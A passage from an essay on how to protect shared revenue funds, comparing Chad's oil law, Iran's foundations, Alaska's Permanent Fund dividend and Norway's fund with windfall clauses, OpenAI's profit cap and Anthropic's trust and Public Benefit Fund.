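| Future Generations Fund | 10 | 0 |
| Priority sectors | 72 | 65 |
| General budget | 13.5 | 30 |
| The region that produces the oil | 4.5 | 5 |

Besides the seemingly modest drop from 72 to 65, the new law made security a priority sector and let ministers extend the list by decree, so the government could call almost any spending a priority. The amendment did improve the law by extending it from the first three oil fields to all of them. Gould and Winters write that Déby also abolished the producing region's share, but the amendment's text keeps it.

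The Future Generations Fund held $36 million when parliament abolished it. Many of the people it was meant for had not been born, so they could not object. Living Chadians had no personal claim to the money either, and no one could have calculated how much the amendment cost an individual farmer.

### How the World Bank lost its leverage

A week after the vote, the Bank froze the London account and suspended its other loans to Chad. In April 2006 rebels attacked the capital, and later that month the oil minister threatened to halt the flow of oil within three days unless the Bank lifted the freeze or the companies paid $125 million directly to the treasury. The Bank gave way by the end of the month. Gould and Winters attribute this mainly to pressure from the United States, whose companies owned 65 per cent of the project, and from France, which supported Déby.

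The companies did not protect the account either. They stopped paying into it for a time at the government's request. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) quotes someone involved as saying that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper".

In July 2006 Chad promised to spend 70 per cent of its total budget on priority sectors. It spent about 58 per cent in 2007, largely because military spending rose sharply. The Bank then asked Chad to repay its loans early, and in September 2008 Chad paid $65.7 million, which freed it from the conditions. International Crisis Group explains that the Bank's alternative was a long and uncertain dispute. The College continued for almost ten years after the Bank left. ITIE Tchad's *Compte rendu de la première session du Haut Comité National*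 (2019) records that it was dissolved in April 2018.

Political economists call this an obsolescing bargain. An investor is in a strong position until it has built something it cannot take away, and then the host government can change the terms. In *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (2017), Gould and Winters apply the idea to the Bank as well as to the oil companies. The Bank lost much of its bargaining power between 2000 and 2008. In 2000 it could hold up a pipeline expected to cost $3.7 billion, about 33 times the Chadian government's yearly revenue of $112 million. By 2008 revenue was over $2 billion a year, and the $65.7 million Chad still owed the Bank was about twelve days' income.

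The evaluators blame the failure chiefly on the government's lack of commitment, and doubt that any other design would have worked without it. The government blames the war in neighbouring Darfur and the rebels, who twice came close to overthrowing it. Both explanations have some merit. A president who expects rebels to reach the capital will spend money on soldiers whatever the law requires, but Déby weakened the College before the worst fighting began.

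The conditions probably did some good while they lasted. The evaluators believe that without the Bank, Chad would still have built the pipeline a year or two later, because oil prices were rising, but would have spent less on priority sectors. More Chadians got clean water and more children enrolled in primary school, but infant mortality rose and every major measure of governance got worse. *Betting on oil*, however, concludes that such efforts in undemocratic states may do more harm than good. The government's military spending grew from about $14 million in 2000 to $315 million in 2009.

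A foreign government or chip supplier that attached conditions to a new AI data centre would face a similar but less severe problem. A pipeline lasts for decades, while the owner of a data centre wants new chips every few years, so conditions on each delivery would keep their force longer than conditions on only the first. They would fail once the owner could buy comparable chips elsewhere, just as Déby could threaten to replace the oil companies operating in Chad with Chinese ones.

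### Iran's foundations

In Chad, Déby had to dismantle a scheme that outsiders had largely designed. In Iran, the people who had just won power designed the scheme and never needed to break its rules.

After Iran's 1979 revolution, courts confiscated the property of the royal family and the old elite. *Beyond the IRGC* (Valadbaygi, 2025) describes how the new state divided the assets it took over. Banks, insurers and heavy industry went to ministries under the prime minister. The rest became "public" property under the Supreme Leader, the country's highest authority, who placed it in foundations called bonyads. Their declared purpose was to serve the poor. One of the largest was the Mostazafan ("downtrodden") Foundation. By the mid-1980s it owned 203 mines and factories, 472 commercial farms, 101 construction firms, 238 trading and service companies and nearly 2,800 properties.

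The Supreme Leader appoints the heads of the main foundations, and neither parliament nor the elected government can effectively inspect the foundations. The government of President Mohammad Khatami, who took office in 1997, tried to change this by listing more than 1,000 of the foundations' businesses for privatisation and seeking oversight of Setad, another large foundation under the Leader. The Guardian Council, which can strike down legislation, blocked the privatisation measures and ruled the oversight unconstitutional. The Leader directly appoints half of the Council's members, so he also had great influence over the body that decided on the foundations' independence.

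Ministries also lost property they ran. In 2006 the Leader issued a decree allowing "public, non-governmental" bodies to own up to 80 per cent of major state companies. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government then transferred many of these assets to the foundations and to firms tied to the Revolutionary Guards, the country's most powerful military force. His successor, Hassan Rouhani, described this as a transfer from "an unarmed government" to "a government with arms", but could not reverse it.

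The foundations did provide relief during the war with Iraq, and most still have a charitable branch. Valadbaygi considers these branches marginal to the business as a whole. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and poor Iranians are not entitled to any particular sum.

Estimates of the foundations' share of Iran's GDP differ by a factor of more than ten. Valadbaygi calculates that the foundations and military firms together produced over half of GDP in 2013. il manifesto attributes about half to the foundations alone. Mohammad-Javad Iravani, who headed the audit department in the Leader's office, put their share at 4.2 per cent, down from 8.2 per cent in 2020, but he had an obvious reason to give a low number. Some of the gap may also come from counting different organisations, or from confusing sales with output. A company that buys parts for 80 and sells the finished goods for 100 adds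 only 20 to GDP. il manifesto also puts Setad's holdings at $52 billion in property and $43 billion in shares, but those figures measure wealth, not yearly output.

A first builder of advanced AI could repeat this arrangement without bad intentions. It might put half its shares into a foundation for humanity, choose the directors itself and exempt the accounts from outside audit. The gift would look generous and might be generous for some years. But no beneficiary could remove a director or sue for an unpaid benefit, so the public would depend on the founder's goodwill, as it had before the gift.

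### Alaska's principal and its dividend

Alaska pays its residents a definite sum from the earnings of its Permanent Fund. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the fund. The state can invest the principal but not spend it, though it can spend the earnings. In 1980 the legislature passed an ordinary law to share part of the earnings among residents, with larger dividends for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck that law down in 1982, and the state paid its first dividends that year under a replacement law that gave residents equal amounts. The state then used a formula based on the fund's recent income to set later dividends.

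The formula worked almost automatically until oil prices fell and left the state with a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 the legislature approved money for the dividend but could not agree on a plan for the deficit (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*). Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so Alaskans received $1,022 each, roughly half of what the formula would have given them (*Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's veto of half of Permanent Fund dividend*, 2017). Overriding a spending veto in Alaska takes three quarters of the 60 legislators, so a governor needs 16 supporters to sustain one.

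State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. With a few exceptions, Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue in advance for a particular purpose. According to Justia's summary of *Wielechowski v. Alaska* (2017), they argued that the 1976 amendment had created such an exception for the fund's income, so the dividend needed no yearly vote and no governor could veto it.

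In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* that the exception covers payments into the fund, but that the dividend has to compete for money every year like any other spending. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the court declined to weigh the merits of the dividend programme. Legislators were now free to set the amount, as the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* observed.

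They have used it. The later figures below come from the Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*, *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702* and *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), and from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | None |
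| 2022 | $3,284 | About $650 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Sabbatini notes in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. Excluding energy relief, the 2026 dividend is also $1,000. But Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) values the fund at $86.3 billion, well over $100,000 for each resident.

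### Capture or ordinary budgeting?

As with the imaginary citizens' dividend at the start, the test is who gained from the cut and whether the losers can undo it. Most of the money stayed with the state. The fund now pays for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations, and the 2025 dividend, at $685 million, cost more than any department except education and health. Walker told Associated Press (2017) that he had to cut the dividend to ensure future ones. Nobody has shown that he or the fund's managers profited, and Alaskans can elect a legislature that pays a larger dividend, so on this evidence the cut was ordinary budgeting.

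However, the cut favoured some people over others. Taking about $1,000 from everybody's dividend works like a tax of $1,000 a head, so a family of four loses 10 per cent of its income if it earns $40,000 and 1 per cent if it earns $400,000. A personal income tax, which Alaska has not had since 1980, would have cost the richer family more and the poorer one less while raising the same amount. High earners therefore had a reason to prefer the veto, and so did oil companies that might otherwise have faced higher taxes. This is ordinary political self-interest, but it could become capture if those who gained also paid to keep the losers from reversing the decision.

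The Juneau Empire also reports that since 2020 Alaska's lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Mexico's governing party timed its land grants in a similar way, but Alaska's legislators have much less power over voters, because everyone eligible receives the same payment regardless of how their village votes.

### Do recipients defend the fund?

Supporters of dividends often argue that recipients will protect the fund that pays them. More than 600,000 Alaskans know what they received last year, so a cut is hard to hide. In 1999 the state held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings for government, and 83 per cent voted no. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising to restore the full dividend formula and repay what earlier cuts had withheld.

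But the legislature did not fund Dunleavy's promise, and Walker had cut the dividend without asking the voters. Wielechowski wanted to write the formula into the constitution and was sure the public would approve. He told the Anchorage Daily News (*Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker’s 2016 veto*, 2017) that the difficulty was getting the proposal through the legislature, which has to agree before the public can vote. Recipients have been able to keep some dividend in existence for more than forty years, but they have not been able to control its size.

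One reason is that people who defend Alaska's dividend often also want the public services that compete with it. A parent wants both the cheque and a working school, and because the state now depends on the fund's earnings, both draw on the same money. The 2025 dividend takes only about a sixth of a yearly payout set at 5 per cent of the fund's value. A citizens' fund financed by AI would face the same competition if wages and the taxes on them disappeared. Its designers could reduce the conflict by giving citizens a fixed percentage of each year's payout, so that the government could increase its own share only by openly changing that percentage.

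Alaska also provides unusually good evidence that legal protection matters. The principal and the dividend are subject to the same voters, governor, courts and oil prices, but the constitution protects the principal, while only an ordinary law sets the dividend. When the state ran short of money, the governor cut the dividend and left the principal alone. The comparison is imperfect because spending the earnings relieved the pressure to touch the principal. If the constitution had also protected the earnings, legislators might have asked voters to release some of the principal instead. The constitutional protection covers only the principal's dollar amount, so keeping it in line with inflation depends on the legislature.

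### Norway's fund

Norway pays its citizens no dividend, and its fund has grown far larger than Alaska's. Prospect puts it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian. The state's oil income goes into the fund, and money can leave only through the national budget, after a vote in parliament. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline of spending, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated this at 4 per cent a year at first and have used 3 per cent since 2017. Three per cent of $390,000 is about $11,700 per citizen each year, which Norwegians receive as public services.

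The guideline is a political agreement with no constitutional force, so a parliamentary majority could abandon it at any time. It also allows governments to spend more in a recession. The fund's openness discourages abuse by making it easy to spot. The fund publishes its value continuously, lists every company it invests in, and discloses how it will vote before shareholder meetings. It invests only abroad, so a minister cannot use it to rescue a factory in a marginal constituency. Chad's road contracts, many of which went to members of Déby's inner circle, would have been much harder to conceal under these rules.

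Norway's finance ministry sets the fund's investment policy, the central bank manages the fund, and a separate council elected by parliament supervises the bank. The equivalent critics in Chad could only publish a report, but Norway's council influenced the appointment of the fund's chief executive in 2020. The bank had named Nicolai Tangen, a hedge fund manager, and planned to let him keep his large stake in the firm he had founded. The council objected to the conflict of interest, members of parliament supported the council, and the press reported on the dispute for months. Tangen gave up his stake before he started the job.

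Prospect also warns that a country that lives on a source of income becomes reluctant to restrict it, which good accounting does not prevent. Norway still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. The fund is probably not the main reason, since oil taxes and jobs would give Norway the same incentive if it had saved nothing, and the fund's foreign shares make the country less dependent on oil. The fund's exposure to AI may matter more, because the largest American technology companies are now among its biggest holdings. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions under the fund's ethical rules, after the finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell shares in some of those companies. Parliament did this openly and ordered a review, but the fund's large shareholding had still made it harder to enforce the rules against those companies.

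### Was it the fund or the state?

Norway already had strong institutions when its oil began to flow in 1971, including parliamentary government since 1884. Perhaps any reasonable fund would have been safe there, and the fund's design deserves little of the credit. Chad's experience supports this view. Its oil money had stronger formal protection than Norway's, with percentages fixed in law, a foreign bank account and oversight by an international lender. Yet Chad's rule lasted less than three years after the oil began to flow, while Norway's has lasted 25.

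Comparing countries with and without funds would be misleading, because governments that keep their promises are also more likely to set up careful funds. Chad is informative because outsiders supplied most of its fund's design, so the quality of the design is little evidence of the quality of the state, and the design still failed.

Comparing Norway with Britain helps to show what the fund itself may have contributed. Britain also had old, stable institutions and a large share of the North Sea's oil, but it set up no national fund and spent the revenue through its yearly budgets. Norway largely did the same for two decades. It passed the law creating its fund in 1990 and made the first deposit only in 1996. Strong institutions evidently do not make a country save. But in neither country did the oil revenue end up with a leader's inner circle. The most plausible reading is that the fund and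 its spending rule explain much of how much Norway saved, and that the country's institutions explain why nobody stole the money. Two countries are a small sample, and Norway also had far more oil per citizen, which made saving easier.

A designer in a working democracy can therefore expect a fund's rules to have a real effect on how much it saves and who gets the income, as they did in Alaska. A designer in a country like Chad should expect much less from the same rules, and would do better to put assets where the ruler cannot reach them, if such a place exists. The harder case is a democracy whose institutions weaken after it sets up its fund, because rules that rely on parliament, auditors and the press for protection would lose it when people most needed it.

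All four governments were also stronger than whoever paid in. Norway can tax its oil companies heavily because the companies cannot move the oil fields, and Iran's revolutionaries took what they wanted. In Chad, the companies stopped paying into the protected account when the government asked them to. A fund for the post-automation economy might depend on a first builder that could refuse the government, or decide which government to obey. The fund's designers would need to secure the shares or the tax while the builder still needs the state's permits, electricity and courts.

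## Binding AI companies through pledges and charters

A company that might become enormously rich can promise away part of the money while it is still unsure it will get any and still depends on investors, staff and courts. Such a promise requires no new law. The best-known design is the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, with OpenAI among their funders. A shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), adds that the promise should take effect before any single company has a serious prospect of earning such profits.

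### What a company would owe

The clause measures a company's yearly profit before income tax as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues treat about 1 per cent of world output as the start of a windfall and offer the brackets below as an illustration. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this bracket | Share of all its profit that a company at the top of the bracket gives away |
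|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1–10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10–100% | 50% | 47% |

A company whose profit equals 2 per cent of world output owes nothing on the first 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent of the next 0.9, and 20 per cent of the last 1:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209 per cent of world output

With world output at about $110 trillion, the company would earn a profit of $2.2 trillion a year and give away $230 billion, a little over 10 per cent of it.

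The rates start low so that small early payments can show that the system works, give the recipients practice, and make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound. When the report appeared, no technology company earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm in the second bracket. The most profitable technology companies have since reached that bracket, but one that earned $150 billion today would owe only $400 million, which is 1 per cent of the $40 billion above the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket.

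The windfall clause therefore covers only extreme profit and does not limit power that a company gains without it. In Goldstein and Salib's sketch of 2045, each of the four AI companies has political power but would owe nothing, because it earns only about 0.015 per cent of world output.

### Why a company might sign, and whether it may

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing could serve a company's own interests by winning goodwill from customers and attracting researchers who care about its conduct. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be slower to tax or seize a company that had already promised to share, particularly foreign governments whose citizens expected some of the money.

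Company law could stand in the way, since directors must act in the company's interests. Most of the legal analysis concerns Delaware, the state where the most large American companies are incorporated. Its courts give directors wide freedom to make donations but require the gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on tax-deductible gifts, which is 10 per cent of taxable income. A company with profits of 2 per cent of world output would give slightly more than that limit, and a richer one would give far more.

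O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. Suppose a board sees a 1-in-200 chance of owing $230 billion in 25 years. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the expected cost is about $210 million today, which a large company could reasonably spend on its reputation. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which no one could sensibly call excessive on the basis of their later value. Those options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, although investors had valued the whole company at only $100 million earlier that year.

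By the same calculation, delay raises the expected cost. With a one in four chance of a payment five years away, it is about $41 billion, which a board could hardly justify as public relations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That makes a large gift easier for them to defend than for an ordinary company, although no court has ruled on a windfall clause.

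The money would go to a distributor, an organisation that signs the contract with the company and then spends or passes on what it receives. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to use money effectively, answer for its decisions, have public legitimacy and be acceptable to the companies. They suggest electing some of its decision-makers, or giving individuals a right to challenge its management in court. They leave open whether the money should go to countries or people, and whether poorer countries should receive more. They also suggest letting companies influence how the distributor spends the money, to persuade them to sign. This is probably their most dangerous suggestion, because a distributor that wants to please a company is less likely to sue it.

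### Could a promise to share slow the race?

A windfall clause might also make AI safer, by reducing what a company loses if a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to a mathematical model in which companies compete to build transformative AI and face strong pressure to deploy it before it is safe.

A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Two companies compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so each gains 50 on average. If one cuts corners while its rival is careful, it wins 70 per cent of the time, but a fifth of its wins end in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Its average gain is 0.7 × 0.8 × 100, or 56, which is more than it would gain by being careful, so it cuts corners.

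Now suppose both companies promise to give half the prize to good causes, and each values a pound given to those causes, by either company, at half a pound of its own. Winning is then worth 75 and losing 25. Being careful still yields 50 on average, while cutting corners yields 0.56 × 75 + 0.3 × 25, or 49.5. The promise leaves neither company worse off on average, and both now prefer to be careful.

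The result holds only if the losing company cares what happens to the money. If it doesn't care about the good causes, the promise only halves the prize, and cutting corners still has the higher payoff, 28 compared with 25. A company would therefore be more likely to slow down for a clause that funds things its own leaders value, which is a problem for anyone who wants the public to choose the recipients.

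In their model, Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. Companies rarely want to withdraw, even after learning each other's capabilities. This is more hopeful than the earlier veil of uncertainty argument, in which a company that pulled ahead expected to lose from sharing. A leader can have a reason to stay in if the clause also protects it from a reckless rival. But this reason disappears when the race ends, and most of the money is due after that.

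### How a company could escape

A company could try to avoid paying by booking its profits in a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by counting the whole group's consolidated profits and binding every affiliate. Splitting the company into independent ones is harder to prevent. Suppose each of the four companies in the 2045 sketch kept 30 per cent of its $10 trillion revenue as profit, or $3 trillion. Together they would owe about $93 billion a year, while a single company with the same $12 trillion in profit would owe about $1.1 trillion. Shareholders of a giant company could therefore save most of the payment by breaking it into four independent ones, unless the contract also bound every successor and added their profits together.

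Profit can also disappear without any trickery. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, $72 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments the company had issued to investors. These became more costly because Anthropic had become more valuable. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same period. Under a promise based on profit, one of the fastest-growing companies in history would have counted as failing. The best remedy is to promise shares instead, or to use the company's market value as the trigger, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest among their alternatives. Directors can't easily push down the share price without angering their own investors.

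The next danger is that the company's own board cancels the promise. In September 2023 Anthropic said it would define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without fully meeting that commitment. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current version did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. But according to the article, the original promise had also included tests for warning signs. Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise a policy it wrote before it knew much about the problem, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

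A contract is stronger than a policy because one side can't cancel it alone. This protection only works if the other side is independent. If the company appoints the distributor's directors, it effectively controls both sides of the contract and can release itself at will.

Even a promise that stays in force is worth little if nobody can sue to enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, so the people who are supposed to benefit have no claim. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The purposes are also too broad for a judge to apply. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2021 charter, which committed it to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and notes that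 later versions changed the wording. A court would find that directors had failed the 2021 test only if their decision was extraordinary.

A pledge is much easier to enforce when it gives a named recipient a definite sum to claim. In 1921 a donor promised Allegheny College in Pennsylvania $5,000, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early, and the college set it aside for scholarships as she had asked, but she then withdrew the rest of her promise. New York's highest court made her estate pay in 1927, reasoning that the college had taken on duties when it accepted the first payment. American courts still differ about when a bare promise to a charity is binding, which is another reason for early payments and for a contract that gives the recipient something to do in return.

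Finally, the company might become too strong for any court to bind. This is the commitment problem again, with a company in the ruler's place. A company like today's would put its own property at risk by defying the courts, since it relies on them to enforce its contracts with customers, suppliers and landlords. That risk would not restrain a company that controlled the police. Handing over the assets before the company grows that strong would be a better safeguard. If an independent trust already held the shares, the company would have to seize them, not merely fail to pay. It could still refuse to pay dividends, and no private contract can protect the public from a company that has stopped obeying the state.

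### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the nonprofit everything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the cap as another possible form of their clause.

Press reports in 2023 said that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would multiply it about sixfold in a decade. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap, turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares. In May that year, Sam Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Investors also had leverage, because SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could have cut its funding by billions of dollars if OpenAI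 had not restructured by the end of the year.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and employees to the first $200 billion of payouts (an invented figure), and leave aside the right to further shares.

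| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the foundation is better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but far worse off if OpenAI is the first to build transformative AI. The foundation gained a valuable asset that it can start spending now. But OpenAI had presented the cap as protection in case AI made a few investors enormously rich, and the public now has a much smaller claim if that happens. The foundation's right to further shares makes up some of the difference, though OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many shares it covers.

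The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene in OpenAI's restructuring because state law makes them guardians of charitable assets. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, but OpenAI dropped that part after talks with both offices. Under the final terms, the nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release, and on safety and security issues the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI also agreed to notify Delaware's attorney general before major governance changes and promised California's attorney general that it would stay in the state.

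These are substantial concessions, and the public would probably have got none of them without an official who had the power to object. But they concern control much more than money, and the attorneys general allowed OpenAI to remove the cap. The controls are also weaker than they look. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation could hardly restrain the company's directors. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper nevertheless recommends that other developers adopt public-benefit structures like OpenAI's. OpenAI has also discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, which would be a separate gift.

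### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and gave their company a different structure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust elects and removes some of the company's directors, and its share was to grow to a majority of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who choose their own successors.

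The Trust can choose directors but cannot give them orders. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had appointed a majority of the board. The directors could, but they have duties to the company and its shareholders as well as loyalty to whoever appointed them.

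Anthropic divided power further when it listed its shares in November 2026. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the share classes in the S-1, the prospectus American companies file before a listing. The Trust holds a special share that elects most of the directors. Another single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and the seven founders control it through their own company. They decide by majority, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains, so four of them can outvote all public shareholders combined on those matters. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share lapses.

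When Anthropic created the Trust, it let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. thezvi concludes from the S-1 that the founders, together with employees who hold another special class of shares, can still overrule the Trust. There is a reasonable case for some such power, because five unelected trustees could make a serious mistake. But a trust meant to restrain a company's leaders is much less useful if those leaders can overrule it with their employees' help.

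Before the listing, the company could enforce the agreement that created the Trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough, but the public could not. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 mentions of the company's public purpose in the prospectus, which also warns that Anthropic cannot assure investors of achieving it. Such a warning has some value because it gives investors notice that the directors may put the mission ahead of profit, which makes it harder for them to complain in court if the directors do. It also makes it harder for anyone to argue that the company guaranteed a result.

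### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund could donate to charity, help workers affected by AI, or pay particular groups of people directly, but it could not fund lobbying or political campaigns. The board may add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline.

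The announcement did not give the baseline. In November, UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that the baseline was the listing price of $83 a share and that the next threshold was about $124.50. The article also reported that the fund had received its 5 per cent, nearly 850 million shares, which suggests that the shareholders had agreed. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* valued the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

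Later thresholds depend on how Anthropic counts a 50 per cent rise. If it measures each rise from the previous threshold, the second threshold is $186.75 (1.5 × $124.50). If it measures every rise from the baseline, a new threshold comes with each additional $41.50.

| Share price | Largest stake if steps compound | Largest stake if counted from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $83 | 5% | 5% |
| $124.50 | 7% | 7% |
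| $166 | 7% | 9% |
| $186.75 | 9% | 9% |
| $207.50 | 9% | 11% |
| $249 (three times the baseline) | 9% | 13% |

At a value of $4.5 trillion, 9 per cent is worth $405 billion and 13 per cent $585 billion. The published descriptions suggest 13 per cent, though not conclusively. Both the October and the November reports measure the rises against a fixed starting point, but neither gives a second threshold. In October, Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic had yet to explain how it would calculate the milestones or whether the stake had a ceiling. It also stressed that the additions are discretionary. The board could add no shares without breaking a promise, so a careful forecast should assume only 5 per cent, worth $225 billion if the company's value triples to $4.5 trillion.

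The fund corrects two weaknesses of the windfall clause. It consists of shares, so accounting losses cannot cancel it. It also exists now, while the clause's large payments would start only once a company earned more than any company ever has. Under the clause's original brackets, Anthropic would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed about $110 billion.

The fund's greatest weakness is that it is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the shares it holds are Anthropic's shares in itself. Until the fund gives them away, their value still belongs to Anthropic's other shareholders, and the company's creditors might have a claim on them if it failed. Anthropic says this form allows more kinds of giving than a registered charity could undertake, which is true and may matter for direct payments to people who have lost work. But an attorney general would have supervised a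 charity, and that kind of supervision secured whatever the public kept at OpenAI.

thezvi reports that the fund's shares carry no votes until it sells them, so the founders cannot use the gift to gain more control. The choice of when to give and to whom still rests with Anthropic's board. The directors elected by the Trust are therefore the closest thing the beneficiaries have to a representative, and those directors also have to answer to the shareholders whose stakes every addition would dilute.

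Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the following months, so it could still fix most of these problems. It could transfer the shares to an independent trust, make the additions automatic, publish the formula, and give a named recipient the right to sue for any additions it failed to make. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, recommended giving the shares directly to the public. At the listing price, they would have been worth a little over $200 per American, or less than $10 per person if divided among everyone in the world, but Anthropic could not have reversed the decision afterwards.

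### Promises by the founders and staff

Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged more than the company itself. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares at $112 billion, based on the listing price. Employees have pledged shares to charities of their choice. The company matches each share with three more for longer-serving staff and one more for newer staff. UA.News reports estimates of $23 billion for the employees' pledges and $53 billion for the company's matching gifts. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, which is a firmer step than stating an intention.

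The people making the pledges seem sincere, and the matching scheme gives employees a strong reason to follow through. But as a way of sharing the income from machines, the pledges belong at the bottom of Trammell and Ho's scale, with philanthropy. The donors choose the recipients, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Some of it may first go into funds that pay out on the donor's recommendation. Donors can't take shares back from these funds but can leave them there for years.

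Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so these promises have not yet faced their first large test.

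## How firmly to fix the rules

A company that has given its shares to an independent trust cannot take them back, but a later government can still change the law on who receives the income. Designers can guard against this by entrenching the rule, which means making it harder to change than ordinary law. Chad's parliament abolished the country's Future Generations Fund by an ordinary vote, whereas Alaska's politicians have left alone the part of their fund that the constitution protects.

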